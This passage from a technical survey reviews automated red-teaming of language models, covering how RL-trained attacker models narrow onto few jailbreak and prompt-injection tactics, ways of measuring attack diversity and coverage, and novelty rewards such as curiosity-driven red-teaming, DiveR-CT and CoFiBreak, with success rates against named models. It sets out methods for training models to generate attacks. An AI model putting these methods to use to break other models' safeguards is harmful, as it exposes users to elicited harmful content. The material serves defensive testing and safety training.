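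The evidence is limited, partly because each setup had only one run. The frozen-target and retrained-target runs already differed in diversity by 0.16 after iteration 2, although their settings had been identical until then. The difference at iteration 12 is more convincing, because the frozen-target run retained 0.496, whereas four runs with a retrained target at the full learning rate retained between 0.70 and 0.89. All the diversity figures depend on one embedding model and one judge, the HarmBench classifier. Attacks that resemble earlier winners may therefore succeed more often because the judge is more likely to label them successful, not because the target is more vulnerable to them.

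Most importantly, Tava did not test whether the reward caused the narrowing. That would have required changing the reward, or measuring how likely the attacker was to write particular attacks before and after each update. The indirect evidence is inconsistent. In the second study, families of tactics that were overrepresented among winners tended to become more common in the next batch, with correlations of 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. In the three earlier runs, the same correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01.

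### Stronger penalties and more randomness

A small KL weight allows the attacks to narrow. Increasing it preserves variety, but much of that variety is among failed attacks. In the toy example, raising $\beta$ to 0.2 keeps B at 47% but leaves more than a quarter of all attempts in C, which works only 5% of the time, and the success rate falls to 41%.

Experiments outside red-teaming show a similar trade-off. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, a larger KL weight delayed the collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty preserves diversity if the starting model is already reasonably capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat. Attacker models often aren't that capable at the start, so *PISmith* (2026) replaces the KL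 penalty with a reward for randomness alone.

A larger KL weight may not prevent narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker with a KL weight of 0.1, 20 times Tava's, and graded rewards, but its attacks still converged on a small set of approaches. Their training differed from Tava's in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the penalty, so that it averages over the reference model's prompts instead of the attacker's, doesn't necessarily broaden the attacks. The reversal changes which attacker is best, but the new best attacker can be just as concentrated, even though in other settings this version of the divergence encourages a model to cover everything the reference model does. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise concludes that neither direction prevents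 collapse, since large rewards can overwhelm the reversed penalty too.

An *entropy bonus* rewards the attacker for being unpredictable without tying it to a weak starting model. The best attacker has the same exponential form, but every possible prompt starts with an equal share. If the three families are the only options and the bonus has a weight of 0.02, A is still 148 times as common as B. In practice, the options are strings of words, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a strong bonus pushes the attacker toward nonsense.

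Bullwinkel and colleagues tested such a bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where the choice of approach usually becomes clear. They trained one attacker with the bonus and one without it, then had each write eight attacks per goal. The bonus raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they raised the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, the attacker's output became incoherent. They also tried rebalancing the training updates to keep randomness steady, but this didn't meaningfully change the distance or the success rate. They read the attacks and found that the bonus had mostly changed wording and surface details, while the underlying approaches stayed much the same.

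Hong and colleagues reported a similar limit in 2024. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, or adding an entropy bonus increased coverage only slightly. An attacker that chooses at random among a few very different prompts can look diverse while missing most of the prompts that would work. Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus depends on which attacks the search has already tried.

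## What counts as a different attack

To reward or even count new attacks, testers need a rule for when two attacks are different. Two prompts can differ in wording but have the same meaning. They can differ in topic (the harm they are meant to elicit) or in tactic (the method used, such as claiming authority or setting the request in a story). They can also exploit different weaknesses in the target model.

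These differences don't always occur together. Beutel and colleagues found attacks that applied the same kind of writing exercise to different harmful subjects, so the topic changed but the tactic didn't. Two tactics can also exploit the same weakness. Claims of authority and claims of urgency might both work because the target relaxes its rules whenever a prompt gives a reason, in which case a single fix would stop both. Developers care most about weaknesses, but these are the hardest to observe, so most measures use wording, meaning, topic or tactic instead.

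### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the attacks differ. Coverage is the share of the target's weaknesses that they reveal. If each family in the toy example exploits one weakness, a thousand varied attacks from family A cover a third of the weaknesses, while one success from each family covers them all.

Diversity is more informative when testers measure it only among successful attacks, because failed attacks can be diverse without revealing anything. In Beutel and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments, the attacker with the highest diversity score was not trained with reinforcement learning and succeeded only 2% of the time.

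Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses. Testers can count how many items on a list of known tactics have worked, or check how well the attacks found by one search cover those from other sources.

### Comparing words and meanings

The simplest measures count shared *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ words. For a prompt $x$ and a set $X$ of other prompts, the n-gram precision is

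$$p_n(x)=\frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_x(g),\,\max_{x'\in X}c_{x'}(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_x(g)},$$

where $c_x(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ appears in $x$. BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, combines the precisions for several values of $n$ and penalizes short texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against the others and averages the results, and the diversity score is 1 − Self-BLEU. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red-teaming with invented personas, uses the single-word version as its main diversity measure, to match earlier work.

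Single-word overlap can underestimate or overestimate how different two prompts are. "Describe the dog that bit the man" and "Describe the man that bit the dog" contain the same words, so their diversity is 0. "Answer like a pirate" and "Reply in buccaneer style" share no words, so their diversity is 1, although they ask for the same thing.

Embeddings handle paraphrases better because they represent meaning. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of prompt $x$, the usual measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of prompts:

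$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j))\big).$$

Attacks can become less varied by one kind of measure but not by the other. Tava measured the *Jaccard distance*, $1-|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, between pairs of attacks on the same request, where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of three-word sequences in the two attacks. The average was 0.95 after the first iteration, and in every run it stayed between 2% below and 4% above that value. In the run with a retrained target, however, the mean embedding distance fell from 0.211 to 0.109.

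The word measure barely changed because even similar attacks share few three-word sequences. The four-word opening that came to dominate the attacks contains only two such sequences. If two 52-word attacks share only that opening, they have 2 of 98 distinct sequences in common, and their distance is still 0.98.

The average embedding distance can also mislead about how many different attacks there are. Suppose one attacker writes two unrelated attacks 50 times each, with a distance of 1 between the two, and another writes ten attacks ten times each, with a distance of 0.4 between any two of the ten. The average is 0.51 for the first attacker and 0.36 for the second, so the attacker with only two attacks looks more diverse.

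The *Vendi score* instead estimates an effective number of different attacks:

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of attacks. The score is 1 if all the attacks are identical and $n$ if all $n$ are unrelated. For the two attackers above, it is 2.0 and 4.2, which puts them in a more sensible order.

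### Counting tactics and unique successes

*AutoPI* (2026) describes a system that searches for prompt injections by working through a list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. It measures coverage as the share of the list with at least one successful attack. Each successful attack is labeled based on its text, so it doesn't count toward a technique that its prompt called for but its text doesn't show.

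Such a count treats one success the same as a hundred. *ASPIRE* (2026), which also tests AI agents with prompt injections, reports two measures of how evenly successes are spread. If a share $p_k$ of successes falls in category $k$, and the list has $K$ categories, the measures are

$$\text{Gini–Simpson}=1-\sum_k p_k^2,\qquad \text{normalized entropy}=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log K}.$$

The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. The table compares two invented searches, each with 100 successes.

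| Successes | Categories found | Gini–Simpson | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in one category, 1 in each of nine others | 10 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20 in each of five categories | 5 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The first search has better coverage and the second has more diversity. A team that wants to know where its model fails should prefer the first, if the nine single successes are real. But a judge that occasionally marks a failed attack as successful could easily have produced them. For safety training, the second search may be more useful, because one example per category might be too few to learn from.

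Counts also rise with the number of successes, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers. Ecologists do this for species with a method called *rarefaction*. If $N_k$ of a search's $N$ successes use tactic $k$, a random sample of $m$ successes contains on average

$$\sum_k\left[1-\binom{N-N_k}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}\right]$$

different tactics. Ten successes from the first search above would cover 1.9 categories on average, compared with 4.5 from the second, although the first covers twice as many with all 100.

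The same reversal occurs in *AutoPI*'s results. At eight successes per attacker, two competitors show more techniques than AutoPI because each of their attacks tends to combine several. AutoPI leads from about 60 successes onward. At 98, it averages 22.9 techniques and the best competitor averages 20.4, a smaller gap than in the full results, where the counts are 31 and 22.

Another option is to count unique successes without a list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many unique, validated vulnerabilities a search finds per unit of time. The difficulty is in deciding what is unique. A simple rule goes through the successes in order and counts $x_i$ only if

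$$\max_{j\in C_i}\,s(x_i,x_j)<\tau,$$

where $C_i$ contains the successes already counted, $s$ is a measure of similarity and $\tau$ is a threshold. The first success always counts. Raising the threshold increases the count without any change in the attacks, and the result also depends on what kind of similarity $s$ measures.

### Raw distance mostly measures topic

Embeddings distinguish attacks mostly by topic. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts that combined 50 harmful goals with tactics from two published lists, then compared pairs of prompts using two embedding models. The table gives average cosine similarities, where higher values mean the prompts are more alike.

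| List of tactics | Embedding model | Same goal and tactic | Same goal only | Same tactic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing the tactic lowers similarity by 0.068, and changing the goal lowers it by 0.370. Across the four rows, changing the goal has 2.3 to 5.4 times as much effect as changing the tactic. A uniqueness threshold of 0.6 would therefore often misclassify attacks for someone interested in tactics. In the first row, it would count a typical pair of different tactics for one goal as duplicates, and one tactic applied to two goals as two unique attacks.

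One model wrote all the prompts, so the exact numbers may not hold for trained attackers. But the pattern is the same for both lists and both embedding models, and it means an attacker can score well simply because testers gave it varied goals.

### Removing the goal before measuring distance

Testers can reduce this effect by removing the part of each embedding that represents the goal. Beutel and colleagues embed the goals themselves and find a set of directions that spans them. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are those directions, the projection onto them is

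$$P=Q(Q^{\top}Q)^{-1}Q^{\top},$$

and what remains of an attack's embedding is

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-P\,\phi(x).$$

As a two-dimensional example of the effect, let the first coordinate represent the goal and the second the tactic. Attack 1 is at (0.96, 0.28). Attack 2, at (0.96, −0.28), has the same goal but a different tactic. Attack 3, at (−0.96, 0.28), has the same tactic as attack 1 but a different goal. The goal direction is (1, 0), so the projection removes the first coordinate and leaves the second.

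| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, different tactic | 0.16 | 2 |
| Different goal, same tactic | 1.84 | 0 |

Real embeddings don't separate goals from tactics cleanly. If some tactics appear mostly with certain goals, removing the goal also removes information about the tactic. Removing too many goals causes a similar problem. In two dimensions, two goals that point in different directions span the whole plane, so removing both leaves nothing.

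Cosine distance also ignores length, so it can magnify the small differences that remain after the projection. The points (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are almost identical, with a cosine distance of 0.0002, but once the projection removes the first coordinate, their distance is 2, the maximum. If the second coordinate is noise, the corrected measure will be high even though there is no real variety.

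Song and colleagues use a related method that removes whatever a linear formula could use to identify the goal, but they caution that nonlinear traces may remain. Other methods don't use projections. AutoPI masks the goal in the text before embedding it. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) subtracts the embedding of each attack's starting prompt from the embedding of the attack, then measures how much these changes differ between attacks.

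The correction can change which attacker looks most diverse. Song and colleagues compared ten attackers on a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, pooling attacks on different requests. With the correction, the attacker from Guo and colleagues' *Jailbreak-R1* fell from second to eighth in diversity, and Song and colleagues' own rose from a tie for fifth to first. Another attacker, ADV-LLM, fell from a score of 0.305 to 0.004, so nearly all its apparent variety had come from the requests. Song and colleagues' first place is weaker evidence than the changes among the other attackers, because they had trained their attacker to increase a corrected distance similar to this one.

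Even a corrected score can differ from a reader's impression. Beutel and colleagues compared Hong and colleagues' method, which rewards novelty, with an attacker rewarded mainly for success. The novelty method scored about four times as high on both diversity measures (0.08 against 0.02 overall, and 0.21 against 0.05 for style). But when Beutel and colleagues read examples of its attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". This judgment was informal, but it is a good reason to read a sample of attacks before trusting a score.

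### Lists of tactics or embeddings

A list shows the target's developers what an attacker is doing and gives them something specific to fix, which an average distance of 0.3 does not. In AutoPI's comparison, for example, more than 99% of the successes of Yin and colleagues' attacker included a claim of authority.

However, the comparison depends on how detailed the list is. The table shows three attackers' results against Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates are for equal compute, and the coverage figures come from longer runs. PIMiner is an attacker that reuses a library of strategies.

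| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, coverage setting | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Yin and colleagues' | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |

All three attackers cover every class when attacks are sorted into six broad classes. If attacks are instead sorted into 132 sub-techniques, AutoPI covers twice as many as Yin and colleagues' attacker, although that attacker's success rate is about twice AutoPI's.

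AutoPI also generates its attacks from the same list used to measure them, which gives it an advantage. To check this, the researchers compared embeddings with the goals masked. In scenarios that the benchmark's standard attack couldn't break, AutoPI's successful attacks were the most varied. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's were as varied as AutoPI's under one embedding model and more varied under the other.

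A list can also miss a loss of variety within a category. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the attacker spread successive attacks more evenly over families of tactics, raising the Gini–Simpson index from 0.60 to 0.72. But attacks with the same tactic and request became more similar, with the average embedding distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

The most serious limitation of a fixed list is that it has no entry for a tactic nobody has thought of, so a search could find such a tactic without being rewarded for it. Comparing embeddings doesn't require a list, but Wang and colleagues point out that distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee variety in either attack style or category of harm.

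*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) instead built the list from the attacks themselves. A language model described how each successful injection had diverted the agent, and an algorithm reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from a separate source. For RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the score leveled off at about 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on another, even as its successful attacks accumulated. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same targets. This approach can identify tactics that nobody listed in advance, but it relies on language models' descriptions and ratings, and the attacks from the separate source all came from one method.

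### Testing what the attacks are good for

Testers can avoid some of these problems by asking what they want diversity for. One purpose is to find failures that other models share. In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained attackers against a small model, Gemma-2b-it, and tried 1,024 of each attacker's prompts on ten other models. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote almost identical prompts, which succeeded 98% of the time on the original target, 91% on one other model and 0% on the remaining nine. An attacker trained with their GFlowNet method, then trained again on the successful prompts it had found, succeeded 85% of the time on the original target and between 23% and 77% on the others.

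Transfer is only indirect evidence of variety. A nearly uniform set of attacks can transfer well if another model shares the weakness, as the 91% result shows, and a varied set can transfer poorly if the weaknesses it exploits are specific to one target.

More recent results also show that diversity alone doesn't determine how well attacks transfer. Song and colleagues trained their attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed its attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded within ten attempts on 71.0% of requests, compared with 24.4% for SEMA, a less varied attacker. But it also succeeded more often on the first attempt, 27.9% to 4.4%, when variety among the ten attempts can't help, so its individual attacks must have been better too. On GPT-5-mini, SEMA succeeded more often within ten attempts, 26.9% to 20.0%, even though its corrected diversity score was less than half that of Song and colleagues'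 attacker.

Safety training tests more directly whether attacks exploit different weaknesses. If training on one attack stops another, the two probably shared a weakness. Lee and colleagues trained copies of Gemma, each to refuse prompts from one of six attackers. The copy trained on GFlowNet attacks was the most robust against the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and none of the other copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacks. However, one of the other attackers had found no successful prompts, so the comparison partly reflects how successful the attackers were rather than how varied their attacks were.

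He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE, attackers that all found many successful prompt injections. They trained two models on those injections, then tested them with three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 tasks. The table gives the success rate of the most effective method against each trained model, so lower is better.

| Model and type of safety training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
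|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks on Qwen, about twice RL-Hammer's 33%, and supplied 7,132 successful injections, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. Yet its attacks produced a less robust model in three of the four comparisons. Each of the 40 test tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so two of those three differences amount to only one or two tasks. The eight-task gap in the first row is harder to attribute to chance.

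PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in every row. They were also the most numerous, so variety may not be the only reason, but PISmith's results suggest that a large number of attacks isn't enough on its own.

A robustness test also has to check that the model still completes ordinary tasks, because an agent that stops working whenever a document looks suspicious will resist most injections. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the Llama model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%, while the same training on PIPETTE's attacks cut it to 30%.

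## Rewarding novelty alongside success

A *novelty reward* gives the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones or from others in the same batch. It would be useless alone, because it would reward almost any strange prompt, and almost all of those fail. The results depend on how testers measure novelty and how they combine it with success.

### Adding, multiplying and setting a threshold

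Suppose each attack gets a score from 0 to 1 for success and another for novelty. The table shows three invented attacks and three ways of combining their scores. The last column uses *gating*, which here means that novelty counts only for attacks with a success score above 0.5.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Sum, novelty counted double | Product | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective but familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
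| New but useless | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly effective and fairly new | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

With double weight on novelty, the sum ranks the useless attack first. The other two methods give that attack zero reward and rank first the one that does fairly well on both scores. The sum gives the same winner at equal weights, where the totals are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The useless attack takes the lead only when novelty counts more than 1.5 times as much as success.

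However, the right weight depends on the target. If developers strengthen the target until every success score is a tenth of what it was, the useless attack wins at any weight above 0.15. The product still ranks the attacks in the same order. Under gating, no attack reaches the threshold, so novelty stops counting and can't help the search find its first success.

Multiplication can favor novel attacks with low success scores. An attack with a success score of 0.1 and a novelty of 1.0 has a product of 0.10, slightly more than the effective but familiar attack. Gating avoids this, but it treats a success score of 0.49 very differently from one of 0.51, so small errors by the judge matter more near the threshold.

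### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

In 2024, Hong and colleagues added novelty to the usual objective. Their method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, trains the attacker to maximize the average of

$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x).$$

The first two terms are the success reward and the KL penalty, and the third is an entropy bonus. The last contains two novelty rewards, one for sharing few word sequences with earlier prompts and one for differing from them in meaning, as measured by embeddings. Both compare a prompt with everything the attacker has written during training, so an attack loses novelty each time the attacker repeats it.

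The toy example shows the effect if we leave out the KL and entropy terms and set the penalty to $\lambda$ times the share of past attempts that came from the same family. An attacker that always chooses the family with the highest current reward will use A until the penalty makes B equally attractive, then alternate between them. At $\lambda=0.5$, it settles at 60% A and 40% B, since 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.4 are both 0.30. Its success rate is 56%, only four percentage points lower than if it never tried B.

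Unlike the balance under a KL penalty, this one doesn't depend on how often the untrained attacker used B, as long as the search finds B. But too much weight on novelty wastes attempts. At $\lambda=2$, the attacker spends 17% of its attempts on C, and its success rate falls to 47%.

Hong and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by training an attacker to add a few words to movie reviews so that the target would continue them with toxic text. The attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained on success and a KL penalty, and its prompts were much more varied. Against targets trained to follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. Exploration can therefore improve success, presumably by leading the attacker to better attacks than the ones it found first.

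They also compared their method with one that rewards variety in the target's replies. That method did little to make the prompts more varied, perhaps because prompts that the attacker has already used heavily can still draw varied replies.

The evidence of greater variety is weaker than it looks, because the two diversity measures in these tests closely resembled the two novelty rewards, and when Beutel and colleagues read the attacks, they found them fairly uniform.

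### Making success a constraint

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) object to maximizing the success score because people might find a reply that scores 0.83 worse than one that scores 0.96. Their method, *DiveR-CT*, requires only that attacks reach a chosen level of success on average, and uses the rest of the objective to encourage variety. It treats readability the same way, by setting a limit on gibberish.

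Training enforces the success requirement by adjusting the weight on success. The weight rises when average success is below the required level. When success is above that level, the weight falls and novelty matters more. Testers choose a success level instead of guessing a fixed weight that can become wrong when the target gets harder. Zhao and colleagues report that the success rate of curiosity-driven red-teaming dropped drastically against Llama models with stronger safety training because its weights were fixed.

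Because the requirement applies to the average, individual attacks can still fail. Suppose the required level is 0.5 and the attacker can use only the three attacks in the table above. The best mixture uses the fairly effective attack 83% of the time and the useless one 17%. Average success is exactly 0.5, and average novelty is 0.67, compared with 0.60 without the useless attack. Gating would give that attack no credit for novelty.

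Zhao and colleagues also identify a problem with comparing each prompt to the whole history. As the history grows, a new prompt has less effect on the average similarity, so an attacker can find one unusual prompt and repeat it with little penalty. (Hong and colleagues' published formula adds up the similarities, but *DiveR-CT* describes the reward as an average.)

Suppose an attacker finds a prompt unrelated to anything in its history and repeats it 100 times. If the history started with 100 prompts, the prompt's average similarity to the history rises from 0 to 0.5. If it started with 10,000, the average rises only to about 0.01, so the repeated prompt still looks almost completely new.

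The remedy is to compare a prompt only with its *nearest neighbors*, the few earlier prompts most similar to it. If the reward uses the ten nearest, the repeated prompt has ten identical neighbors after ten repetitions, so its novelty falls to zero no matter how long the history is.

Zhao and colleagues report that their attacker produced more varied prompts than earlier methods at several levels of success, and that safety training on those prompts made models more resistant. But in both their method and Hong and colleagues', the attacker chooses what harm to elicit. Song and colleagues point out that diversity then mixes changes of topic with changes of tactic, so an attacker can be rewarded for novelty when it applies an old tactic to a new topic.

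### Rewarding a change of style

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues separated the topic from the tactic by giving the attacker a goal and asking for several attacks on it in a row. In training, each sequence had five attacks. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and after the first attempt it earned a novelty reward of

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\;\text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big),$$

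where $x_T$ is the new attack, the $x_t$ are earlier ones in the sequence, and $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is the embedding with the goal removed. The maximum means that one close match is enough to eliminate the reward. The history also stays short, so it can't grow until repetition stops mattering.

The first attack in a sequence has no predecessors, so its reward depends on how closely it resembles an example attack written for that goal. Most of the examples don't work, but they vary widely, so rewarding resemblance to them discourages the attacker from starting every sequence in the same way. The total reward is the product of the success score, a length penalty and either the resemblance score, for the first attack, or the novelty reward, for later ones.

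The table gives results for attempts to get unsafe content from GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attacks per goal. The ± figures show the spread across three training runs.

| Training | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Success only | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Specific goals and examples | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
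| The same, with rewards for any difference | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| The same, with rewards for differences in style | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The full method, in the last row, has more than twice the style diversity of the curiosity-driven attacker. Its success rate is also higher on average, but the curiosity-driven runs varied so much that this difference means little. The row for specific goals and examples, which has no novelty reward, already shows more than half of the full method's gain in diversity over success-only training.

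The success rates come from a general moderation tool. These attackers largely ignored the specific goals, and adding the novelty reward reduced the share of attacks that achieved them from 15% to 3% in both versions that used it.

The prompt-injection experiments did not have this problem. The full method succeeded on 35% of attacks with a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 without the novelty reward. Both gaps are smaller than the spread across runs. Rewarding any difference gave the highest success rate, 42%, but the lowest style diversity of the trained attackers, 0.50.

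Novelty rewards had a clearer effect over repeated attempts. Attackers trained with them produced more varied attacks as a sequence went on. The attacker without them mostly repeated itself, even though it was instructed to try something different each time.

The novelty reward compares an attack only with others in its own sequence, so an attacker could learn five tactics, use them in the same order for every goal, and still collect the full reward for novelty each time.

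### Penalizing what earlier attackers would write

A novelty reward needs a measure of similarity, but this doesn't have to be an embedding. In 2025, Li and colleagues used the attacker's own probabilities. They trained a series of attackers to make a target produce a chosen text $y^*$, and rewarded attacker $i$ with

$$\log p(y^*\mid x)-\lambda\log\bar\pi_{i-1}(x),$$

where $\bar\pi_{i-1}$ is a weighted average of the earlier attackers. The first term is higher when the prompt makes the text more likely. The second is a bonus for prompts that earlier attackers would seldom write.

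The first attacker often learned just to ask the target to repeat the text, which works but reveals little about the target. The penalty lowered the reward for such requests, so the second attacker found other strategies, such as opening with a summary or a list of topics that led naturally to the text. Every attacker started from the same initial model, so none had to unlearn an earlier one's strategy. The researchers kept all the attackers, which preserved the earlier strategies.

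Li and colleagues report more varied prompts than a single round of training produced. But the combined reward is a sum, so novelty can compensate for poor results. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the earlier attackers give a familiar prompt a log probability of −20 and a new one −60. The new prompt gets 4 more points of novelty reward, so it can make the chosen text about 55 times ($e^4$) less likely than the familiar prompt does and still earn the same total reward.

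An attacker could also make a prompt improbable by filling it with odd words. Li and colleagues limit this with another term that penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability.

### CoFiBreak's combination of rewards

CoFiBreak, which Song and colleagues released in October 2026, combines several of these ideas. Its attacker plans a multi-turn conversation toward a given harmful goal. The success score is a rescaled version of Bullwinkel and colleagues' rubric formula. Only attacks that score above a threshold can earn the two kinds of novelty reward.

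The first rewards neglected tactics. A language model labels each turn with tactics from a fixed list. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the share of labels in attack $i$ that name tactic $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average of that share over the successful attacks in the same GRPO group. The reward is

$$-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k+0.3\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}.$$

The first sum is large for attacks that use tactics the rest of the group rarely uses. The second favors attacks that concentrate on a few tactics. If one tactic accounts for 80% of the group's use and another for 20%, an attack that uses only the common tactic earns 0.22, and one that uses only the rare tactic earns 1.61.

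Each attack needs a score for its own contribution to the group's diversity. If the reward were the diversity of the whole group, every attack in the group would get the same amount, and GRPO would cancel it out by subtracting the group average.

The second kind of novelty reward compares embeddings after removing the goal. One part measures an attack's distance to the most similar successful attack in the group, and another measures its average distance to its nearest neighbors in a store of earlier attacks. These distances can distinguish two attacks that use the same tactic but differ in persona, setting or format.

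CoFiBreak standardizes success and each kind of novelty separately before adding them, so that a reward with a wide range doesn't dominate by accident. It also limits how much standardization can magnify small differences, since nearly equal novelty scores may differ only by noise.

### What CoFiBreak's rewards achieved

The most useful comparison is with SEMA, an earlier attacker trained with the same success score and target but no novelty reward. On 520 harmful requests, CoFiBreak's attacker succeeded on the first attempt 82.7% of the time and SEMA's 77.2%. Within ten attempts, the rates were 98.8% and 97.1%. CoFiBreak's diversity score was about twice as high, at 0.363 against 0.174. On a second set of 159 requests, their success rates were almost equal, and CoFiBreak's diversity was again much higher.

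As a more independent check, Song and colleagues counted tactics with a separate list of 397 entries. They replayed the attacks on three newer models and compared equal numbers of successes. CoFiBreak's successes covered 1.9 times as many tactics as SEMA's on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most successful tactics differed between models, so an attacker that uses only a few tactics could miss an important weakness in one of them.

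Song and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. The table gives results for 30 requests with five attempts at each. Its diversity scores include the effect of the goal, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Version | Success per attempt | Success within five | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No reward for neglected tactics | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
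| No reward for distance | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Distance without removing the goal | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| Success threshold set to zero | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

The last row is a real example of the problem shown in the three-attack table. Without an effective threshold, diversity is highest and success is lowest. The 25-point drop in success per attempt is too large to be chance in a sample of 150 attempts. The other differences in that column are at most about ten points and could be chance. The distance rewards appear to account for most of the diversity, but the diversity score also measures distance.

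Gating doesn't remove the need to choose weights. When Song and colleagues raised the weight on both kinds of novelty from 0.7 to 1.5, success within five attempts fell from 93.3% to 73.3%.

The way the rewards combine may explain this. Suppose half the attacks in a group succeed, so that success adds 1 to an attack's advantage and failure subtracts 1. A successful but familiar attack might be one standard deviation below average on all three novelty scores. At the usual weight, novelty subtracts 1.12 from its advantage, leaving −0.12, which is still far better than the −1 of a failed attack with average novelty. At a weight of 1.5, novelty subtracts 2.4, leaving −1.4, so training would discourage the successful attack more strongly than the failed one.

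The language-model calls for a training run cost about $24, and none are necessary once training ends.

### When a novelty reward makes training collapse

Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results with a simpler method. They had an untrained model write a set of reference attacks, then trained the attacker with a reward that gave equal weight to success and to low average similarity to those references.

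Adding a novelty term to the reward worked fairly well in one setup. Success fell slightly on familiar goals and rose on new ones, and the successful attacks were more varied than those of the untrained model. But with the same term, training collapsed in the setup that had worked best without it, and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals. The researchers could not explain the collapse. Each result comes from a single run, and they lacked the computing power to try other weights for the term.

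The size of the success reward may have contributed. The paper's appendix gives it as 0.2 in both runs, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best setup. If 0.2 is correct and the novelty term is the plain average similarity, a failed attack with a similarity of 0.2 would earn more than a successful one with a similarity of 0.5. But this would also have been true of the run that went well, so it can't be the whole explanation.

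The reference set also never changed, so an attacker that found one successful attack unlike all the references could repeat it forever without losing any novelty reward. This is an extreme form of the problem that Zhao and colleagues identified. Even in the successful setup, the gain was hard to see. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they found no features that the novelty reward had added.

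### Gaming the novelty score

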